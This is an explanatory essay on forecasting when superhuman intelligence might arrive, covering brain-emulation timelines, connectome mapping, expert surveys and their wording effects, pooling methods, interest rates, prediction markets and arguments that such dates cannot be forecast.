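Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined the hardware forecast with guesses about the other steps. A Monte Carlo model runs many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's model picked:

- a level of detail, centred on level 5
- a budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to historical data but levelling off eventually
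- a year within the next three decades when large-scale scanning research begins
- the time scanning then takes, typically about ten years
- the time neuroscientists take to learn how to turn scans into working models, which has a much wider spread.

In each run of the model, emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. The median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040.

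These figures assume that emulation arrives at some point. In 20% of the runs it never did, because computers stopped improving before they were powerful enough. The chance of arrival by 2050 was under 25% among the successful runs, so it was under 20% among all runs. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% failure rate seriously. The model also assumes that neuroscientists can work out how to interpret the scans.

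The choice of curve and data for one input, the cost of computing, moved the model's median by more than fifty years. An earlier version used different price data and had a median of 2059. Robin Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that this version made the cost reach a floor too soon. Sandberg later tried a curve with no floor, and the median moved to 2115. Removing this limit on progress made the forecast later because a plain exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing shows slower improvement than computers had made since 2000.

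Hardware was the last step to be ready in 56% of the runs of Sandberg's model, and neuroscience in 35%. The model now seems to put too much weight on hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues think the more fundamental limit is a shortage of biological data for setting the parameters of brain models, and that the main hardware problems are memory and moving data between chips. If they are right, the date depends mostly on the neuroscience step, which Sandberg called the hardest to estimate. He described his model as largely a way of combining his own guesses, and it is useful for showing which guesses matter.

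### From a fly to a human

In 2008, the largest complete brain map was still that of a worm with 302 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million connections between them. A human brain has about 618,000 times as many neurons as the fly's (86 billion ÷ 139,255), or a little over 19 doublings.

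In September 2026 a consortium published a single map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the work at the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. Schons reports that a new tracing program from Google cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. But a mouse neuron can take 40 hours to proofread, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron, so the larger size of mammalian neurons would roughly cancel that saving. The group's next targets are two kinds of small fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

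In mice, the best result covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue and found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. They quote Francis Crick, who in 1979 gave the "exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of the impossible. They have not quite achieved this, because they have proofread only some of the neurons. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the block. At that rate, they would need about 600,000 years to image a human brain, which is about 1.2 million times larger than the block.

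The cost of mapping brains has been falling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm map of 1986 and about $100 in recent work on fish larvae, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of one cent per neuron. That is another 13 halvings, which would take until about 2095 at the old pace. Reaching that price by 2050 would require a halving every two years. The price may fall even faster than that for a while. Schons thinks recent advances could make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron, compared with about $1,000 per rodent neuron now for proofreading alone.

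Even with a cheap map of the brain, researchers would still have to make the model work. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that a co-founder presented it as a complete fly brain emulation in a virtual body. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. Signals from the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons. Every 15 milliseconds the software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which the developers of the virtual body trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

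A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. Eon's simulated fly uses a handful, and it largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. The simulated fly's wiring does contribute something, because the same brain model, without a body, had already reproduced activity seen in real flies when they taste sugar. But Eon Systems says the result doesn't prove that a wiring diagram is enough to recover everything a fly does. The wiring of the worm C. elegans has been known for forty years, and still nobody has a faithful emulation of it.

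People can easily underestimate how hard brain emulation is. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in ten years. He later led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of around €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in 2014, partly because they thought its goals were unrealistic, and the project changed its leadership and aims. It ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and research software but no emulated human brain. Anyone who checked Markram's timeline against the separate steps would have had good reason to doubt it. In 2019, when the ten years were up, nobody had a complete wiring diagram of even an adult fly's brain.

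Current forecasts put emulation further away, with wider margins of error. Schons gives optimistic dates of the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, provided someone first emulates an animal with under a million neurons. The human date, Schons adds, could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says such a simulation is likely a few decades away.

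### Would an emulation be predictable?

Yampolskiy's proof applies to minds more intelligent than the person predicting them. A newly started emulation of a schoolteacher, running at normal speed, would be about as intelligent as the schoolteacher. Her husband could probably guess what it would say about most things, because he has known her for years.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a whole society by assuming that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other machines can match people, and then applying ordinary economics and psychology to them. One of its central predictions is that wages would fall to about the cost of running an em. If running one costs $10 an hour and employers will pay $15, making another copy is profitable, and copying continues until the wage is close to $10. Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people whom employers found especially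 productive. He expects ems to typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy to double every month or so.

The wage argument forecasts an outcome without predicting any em's choices. It holds only if owners are free to make copies, which a law could prevent, and if ems still respond to incentives roughly as people do.

At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through about nineteen years in a calendar week. The schoolteacher's husband might be right about her emulation on Monday and hardly know it by Sunday. Vinge called this kind of mind weakly superhuman. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations could reach only about five times human speed and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. At that speed, the husband's knowledge of her emulation would take years to go out of date.

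Copying could make a single em easier to predict, because someone could try out a proposal on a copy first, as with the second Deep Blue. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that even with noise, an emulation would stay within the range of what the original person might have done. The behaviour of a large group of copies is much harder to predict. Nobody has observed a person making ten thousand copies of herself in a few hours, or how those copies would cooperate, so evidence from ordinary human societies may not apply.

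The number of emulations that could run at first depends on which step is finished last. In Sandberg's model, if hardware is last, $1 million buys at most one emulation at first, and emulations of smaller animals give plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, computers may already be powerful enough to run many emulations at once, or a few extremely fast. Society would then have very little time to observe a single slow emulation before facing large numbers of them.

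The strongest reason to doubt that emulations would stay human-like is that they could be modified. Builders who can emulate a brain without understanding it would find it hard to redesign one, which should keep early emulations fairly human. But they could try small changes on thousands of copies and keep the changes that worked, and after enough rounds the result might have little in common with the person scanned. Changes could also happen by accident. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a model with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change would drift away from the original person, much as someone changes after years on a drug, and might enter states that no living brain can reach.

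Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. There would then be no original person whose spouse or old friends forecasters could consult, so they could rely only on general knowledge of human psychology.

An emulation is easiest to predict when it is an ordinary person running on a computer, but at that stage it isn't superhuman. Speed, copies and modifications could make it superhuman, but they also make it hard to predict. As Bostrom suggested, the original person's motives might still be a guide to its goals, if they survived the changes.

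### Before or after AGI?

Few people who have studied both routes still expect emulation to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and finds almost no overlap between those dates and the ones for human emulation. Even Schons's optimistic date for emulation is in the late 2040s, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for fully automated coding. Emulation also receives far less effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

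Brain emulation might arrive before AGI if governments stopped AI development for decades, or if AI research stalled and some of its funding moved to neuroscience. Hanson's forecasts assume this order, so they are much less informative about 2050 if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

AGI could also bring emulation forward. It might trace neurons and design experiments at almost no cost, but it couldn't speed up the chemistry much. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a minimum of about six months after AGI if everything works the first time, and describes several years as more plausible. An emulation by 2050 may therefore be more likely than Sandberg's model implies, but mainly in futures where designed AI has already reached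 human level.

Emulation raises the probability of superhuman intelligence of any kind by 2050 only by the chance that it succeeds and designed AI doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives designed AI a 70% chance, and gives superhuman emulations a 10% chance if designed AI hasn't made it by then. The total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%. The 10% may be too high, because a war or a chip shortage that stopped designed AI would probably hold back emulation too.

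## What surveys and forecasting tournaments say

Surveys and tournaments combine the guesses of hundreds or thousands of people, whereas Sandberg's model of emulation largely combined one person's guesses and the AI Futures Project publishes the judgements of three people. Someone who answers a survey doesn't have to say which route will lead to superhuman intelligence or how the machine would work, let alone what it would do. They may give a 30% chance by 2050 because of time horizons, brain scans, or a feeling that their field is moving fast, and the organisers can use the answer whatever the reason.

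Pooling helps because some errors cancel. Suppose each of 100 forecasters typically misses the true date by 20 years, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their dates will typically miss by only 20/√100 = 2 years. But real forecasters read the same news and try the same products, so their errors are related. If σ is the typical error of one forecaster and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

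σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts misses by about 14 years, and adding a million more forecasters would barely reduce that error.

Averaging probabilities has a more dependable benefit. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the pooled forecast scores 0.16. Whenever people disagree, the pooled forecast's score is better than the average of their scores by exactly the variance of their forecasts (here 0.04). The pooled forecast can still be worse than the best forecaster in the group, and averaging does not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

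### The main results

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey sent in 2012 and 2013 to about 550 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The 170 people who replied gave a median of 2040 for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. The mean was 2081 because a few people chose dates centuries away. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never".

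Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a demanding standard that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved to 2047.

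The project surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems. Even when respondents gave it, the 2054 date was hard to reconcile with the previous year's HLMI date of 2047, because a machine that can do every task should be able to solve such a problem.

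In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a probability of about 20%, and experts 46%.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

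Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, uses its own definition, which requires a single system to pass a long conversational test against expert judges, do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car. During 2025, the users' median forecast for such a system was in the early 2030s.

| Group | Asked in | Event | 50% date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
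| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | over 50% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | under 50% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2022 | Same | 2060 | under 50% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | Same | 2047 | just over 50% |
| Persuasion tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | after 2050 | about 20% |
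| Persuasion tournament, experts | 2022 | Same | after 2050 | 46% |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | One system passes a set of tests | early 2030s | over 50% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 2057 | about 40% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Same | after 2050 | just over 40% |

The dates in the table can't be read as a trend because they are for different events. People surveyed in 2012 gave an earlier date than those surveyed in 2023, but for an easier event. Answers depend heavily on the event. Müller and Bostrom also report a 2006 vote at a Dartmouth College conference on when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never.

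The three AI Impacts surveys used the same wording, so the change from 2060 to 2047 probably reflects a real change of opinion. Superforecasters also seem to have changed their minds. In 2022 they gave less than half the experts' probability for 2050, and in 2026 they gave slightly more than the experts did. The questions and the people differed between those years, but LEAP members who answered twice over nine months also raised their estimates of AI's importance to society in 2040. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

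### Why LEAP's median of 2050 means about 40%

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that a company kept to itself wouldn't count. This definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI in two ways, because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person.

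The Forecasting Research Institute reported that most experts expect AGI this century and gave 2050 as their median forecast. It would be easy to conclude that experts think AGI by 2050 is as likely as not. But 2050 is the median only for futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, and the median expert gives those futures 80%. The institute also published the years by which experts gave 25% and 75% on the same condition, so one can work out three points on the unconditional curve:

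- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here are three invented panellists:

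| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Cleo | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own forecasts is 30%. The two methods agree exactly if ranking people by how confident they are that AGI will ever arrive gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably roughly true of real experts, so 40% is likely to be close.

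It is also a forecast of the panel's opinion. Someone might expect AGI in 2046 but expect people to argue until 2051 about whether it really is AGI. Their probability that AGI will exist by 2050 would then be higher than the one they gave.

On another LEAP question, experts gave an average 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, which is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 from the arithmetic above. The two figures are compatible if AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Some of the difference may also arise because the 35% is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up.

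### Adding the gap between AGI and superhuman intelligence

None of the events in the table is superhuman intelligence. To get from AGI to superhuman intelligence, a forecaster has to consider each year *t* in which AGI might arrive and ask how likely it is that the remaining step fits into the time left before 2050:

*P*(superhuman by 2050) = Σ *P*(AGI arrives in year *t*) × *P*(gap ≤ 2050 − *t*).

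A rough calculation can use just two periods. LEAP's figures imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and another 20% chance that it arrives between then and 2050. If the typical arrival year is 2034 in the first period and 2045 in the second, that leaves 16 and 5 years respectively until 2050.

For the length of the gap, one can borrow the 2023 survey's medians of 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. A straight line between those points gives 35% within 16 years and about 15% within five. The total is

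0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 10%.

Someone who expects a fast transition might use 80% and 60%, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%. Even if there were no gap between AGI and superhuman intelligence, the probability could not exceed 40%. So two people who accept the same forecast of AGI could give probabilities of superhuman intelligence that differ by a factor of nearly three. Few surveys have asked about the gap.

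The evidence on the gap is also weak. Only 282 people answered the question in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording, which counts a machine as "vastly better" if it is "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that was no better than a good lawyer would therefore qualify if it did the same work for almost nothing, so some of the 60% may be for cheap machines rather than superhuman ones.

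Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. The groups surveyed disagreed more about this than about when HLMI would arrive. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a 90% chance within thirty years, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

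Much of this disagreement may be about how much AI would speed up research, including research on AI itself. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 299 people rated an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest put its chances near even.

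### Tasks and occupations

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't plausibly explain such a large gap. Respondents may think of a job as more than a list of tasks, or find it easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a particular surgeon. Either way, many of them can't have had a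 settled view of when machines will outdo people at everything.

Two equally good ways of asking about HLMI gave median forecasts of a 50% chance that were two decades apart. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their median answer for 50% was within 20 years, or by 2043. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Their median answer was only 30% for 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063.

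Expertise in AI doesn't prevent these effects, because they come from having to turn a vague impression into a number. Readers who see a single survey date should therefore check which wording produced it. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has received far more coverage than the one for full automation.

LEAP had a different problem with wording. An early question asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 best matched events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute amended the report after a critic writing as titotal objected, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose that scenario.

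The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario differs from the probability that the scenario will happen. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" sees no chance of a majority choosing it. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will, expects the same average share but sees a 23% chance of a majority. A scenario can also be the closest match to what happened and still describe it poorly. The 2026 AGI question avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities by asking for the chance that more than half the panel would agree.

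### One set of answers, several curves

A survey's forecast depends partly on how an analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and made several different choices from Grace and colleagues. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, and took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. The result was a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

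Three curves based on the same survey give different probabilities for 2050. Grace and colleagues' curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives slightly more than 50%, their curve for full automation gives slightly less than 20%, and Adamczewski's combined curve gives a little over 20%.

The choice of curve for each person mattered much less. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match a person's three answers and sometimes fits them badly. Adamczewski replaced it with curves that match every answer exactly, and the pooled dates hardly changed.

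Whether to take the mean or the median is harder to settle, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better. Analysts can also take the geometric mean of odds, by multiplying the odds given by *n* people, taking the *n*th root, and converting the result back into a probability. If one person gives 1% and another gives 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person lowers their answer to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

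The geometric method is better if the person who gave 0.1% has good reasons for being so sure, and worse if they typed a small number to mean "very unlikely". It is unusable for this survey because, for nearly every year, some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve determines the combined result.

Any pooled curve also hides how much people disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%, so calling this a consensus around 20% would be misleading. Sarma and colleagues give a similar example from 2025, when a quarter of the experts in one survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

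### Who answers

A survey's results can depend on who is invited and who replies. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the participants in the AGI conferences replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The conference participants, many of whom had chosen to work on general AI, supplied 72 of the 170 replies. But their median date for HLMI was 2040, only ten years earlier than the most cited authors' median. AI Impacts got a much larger difference by asking about occupations instead of tasks.

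In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts reached answered its survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this, including keeping the topic out of the invitation. AI Impacts also offered each respondent $50. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so the results lean somewhat towards junior researchers. The precautions make a large bias less likely, but nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

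People inside AI companies know the newest systems best, but they also have the most reason to believe in them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, while only 5% of American workers said the same about theirs. Part of that second gap probably reflects real differences between jobs, since AI is better at programming than at nursing or plumbing.

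Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions doesn't yet show whose long-range dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### Interest rates

A survey respondent loses nothing by being wrong about 2050, whereas investors can lose money, so some economists look for a forecast in interest rates. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

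*r* = δ + γ*g*,

where *g* is the expected growth of people's consumption, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer, and δ is their impatience, including any yearly risk that they won't live to spend their savings. If investors expect transformative AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more. If they expect it to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. Rates should rise in both cases.

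It matters a great deal how sure they are. As an invented example, let γ be 1, impatience 1% and growth 2%, so that the interest rate is 3%. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years then costs e^(−0.03 × 30) = $0.41. If investors are certain that growth will jump to 10% fourteen years from now, the interest rate averages 7.3% over the thirty years and the bond costs $0.11. If they give the jump a 40% chance, the price is

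0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.11 = $0.29,

which is a yield of only 4.1%. A 40% chance of an economic explosion adds about one percentage point, because the bond gets most of its value from the futures in which nothing unusual happens.

Government borrowing, or companies borrowing to build data centres, could easily move long-term rates by that much. For much of 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded about 2.5%. That is hard to reconcile with investors being sure of explosive growth within fifteen years. But they may still have given such growth a substantial chance, because nobody can measure impatience precisely enough to say whether the yield would have been 1.5% without AI.

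Interest rates also reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so they are evidence about AI's economic effects more than about the arrival of superhuman AI. A superhuman machine might have little effect on rates if its owners kept it in a laboratory or governments barred it from most uses.

### Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market can bet directly on the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Suppose one contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if it exists by then, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. In a market that settles next week, a trader who believes the chance is 40% will pay up to 40 cents for the "yes" contract, so prices tend to reflect what traders believe.

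This does not hold over 24 years. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 at the end of 2050 is worth 39 cents now. The "yes" contract is then worth 0.4 × 39 ≈ 16 cents to them and the "no" contract 0.6 × 39 ≈ 23 cents. The two prices must add up to about $1, so this trader has no reason to buy either contract while "yes" costs between 16 and 77 cents. A market could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds.

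Even with interest, the winnings could be worth little to traders. If superhuman machines make everyone rich, an extra dollar won't matter much to the winners, and if the machines kill everyone, nobody will collect. Suppose the trader thinks everyone dies in half of the futures that make up the 40%. The "yes" contract is then worth only half as much to them, although their forecast of the date hasn't changed. The price will therefore tend to understate traders' private probabilities.

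Traders also have to guess how the operator will resolve a dispute over whether a machine is superhuman. Markets on narrower questions that settle within a year or two avoid most of these difficulties, but their prices don't directly give a probability for 2050.

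## The view that the date itself cannot be forecast

Some critics think nobody is in a position to know whether superhuman intelligence will arrive by 2050, including the people who answer survey questions about it. Most of their reasons would apply to any invention that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, and have nothing to do with the strangeness of superhuman minds.

### Popper and the wheel

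Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. History depends heavily on what people know, and they can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. Predicting a discovery in full would require describing it, and anyone who can describe it has already made it. Popper thought the same limit applied to machines, because a computer can't get its own future results without first doing the whole calculation.

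The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a man in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it later.

If superhuman intelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can say what that idea is, and it is hard to see how anyone could know when someone will have it.

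But the man invents the wheel only because his friend asks for details. He could have correctly predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, even if he didn't know what it would be. Arrival forecasts are similar because they describe what a machine will be able to do, not how it will work. AI researchers gave a date of about 2054 for a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, which was wrong by decades. Their error didn't come from lacking the proof, since someone could have correctly guessed 2026 without it.

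Popper's argument rules out a timetable of discoveries. A forecaster who can't list the missing ideas has to guess how many there are and how quickly researchers find such things. Suppose one idea is missing and each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds it. The chance of finding it by the end of 2050, 24 years from now, is 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance by 2050 is 21%. If two ideas are missing, each with a yearly chance of 5%, and nobody can start looking for the second until the first is found, the chance of finding both by 2050 is 34%. Popper's argument is compatible with all three forecasts and gives no reason to prefer one of them.

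### Probabilities without a reference class

In January 2022, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* printed predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by mid-century. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science* that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". He argued that research can stall for decades, as it has on unifying the forces of nature, or speed up suddenly, as AI did with deep learning, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. He was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, but not that the machines would be far smarter.

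By the middle of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio himself estimated that superhuman AI was probably five to twenty years away. He had previously expected it to take decades or longer. The new estimate could be as baseless as the ones he had criticised in 2022, so it doesn't show that he was wrong then. But his examples from physics and deep learning were only reasons to give a wide range of dates. Someone who thinks that progress might stall for fifty years or leap ahead in five can assign probabilities to each outcome.

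In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Their reasoning also applies to forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because it has records of many similar drivers, who form a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits and can count craters. Superhuman AI has no reference class, and there is no accepted theory of what it would take to build it. Forecasters therefore have only their intuition to rely on, and expressing it as a figure such as 35% makes it look like a measurement.

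Research on expertise gives some reason to distrust intuitions about when superhuman AI will arrive. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and insurance analysts perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast superhuman AI get no such feedback.

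These objections are a good reason to ignore the difference between a 35% and a 45% forecast for 2050, but a weaker reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 80%. How well a case fits a reference class is a matter of degree, since every driver is also unique and an insurer has to decide which other drivers are similar enough. Parts of the forecast, such as the price of chips and the length of task an AI can finish, have long records, even though the whole does not. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly recommend policies that work across a range of estimates, but a government still needs some idea of how wide that range should be. If it decides that superhuman AI before 2050 isn't worth preparing for, it has in effect assigned that outcome a low probability.

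### When machines do the research

Once AI does most of the research on AI, the pace of progress depends on how good its ideas are. Nobody can foresee those ideas, so being unable to predict AI's actions could also prevent us from forecasting when superhuman intelligence will arrive.

Economists who study the question use a number called *r*, which is how many times AI ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Ability has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research effort doubles ability twice. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research effort has to double twice for ability to double once.

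Suppose that the hardware is fixed and that AI does all the research. To double ability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of ability therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 3.3 years at *r* = 2 and about 53 years at *r* = 0.7. If AI took over the research at the end of 2030, it would be a thousand times more able by 2034 at *r* = 2 and by 2084 at *r* = 0.7.

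Nobody has measured *r* for AI research done entirely by AI, because no such research exists yet. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, estimated it from past human improvements to software. They got about 0.8 for a chess program and more than 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI, with a median of 1.2. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, where a small error in *r* matters most.

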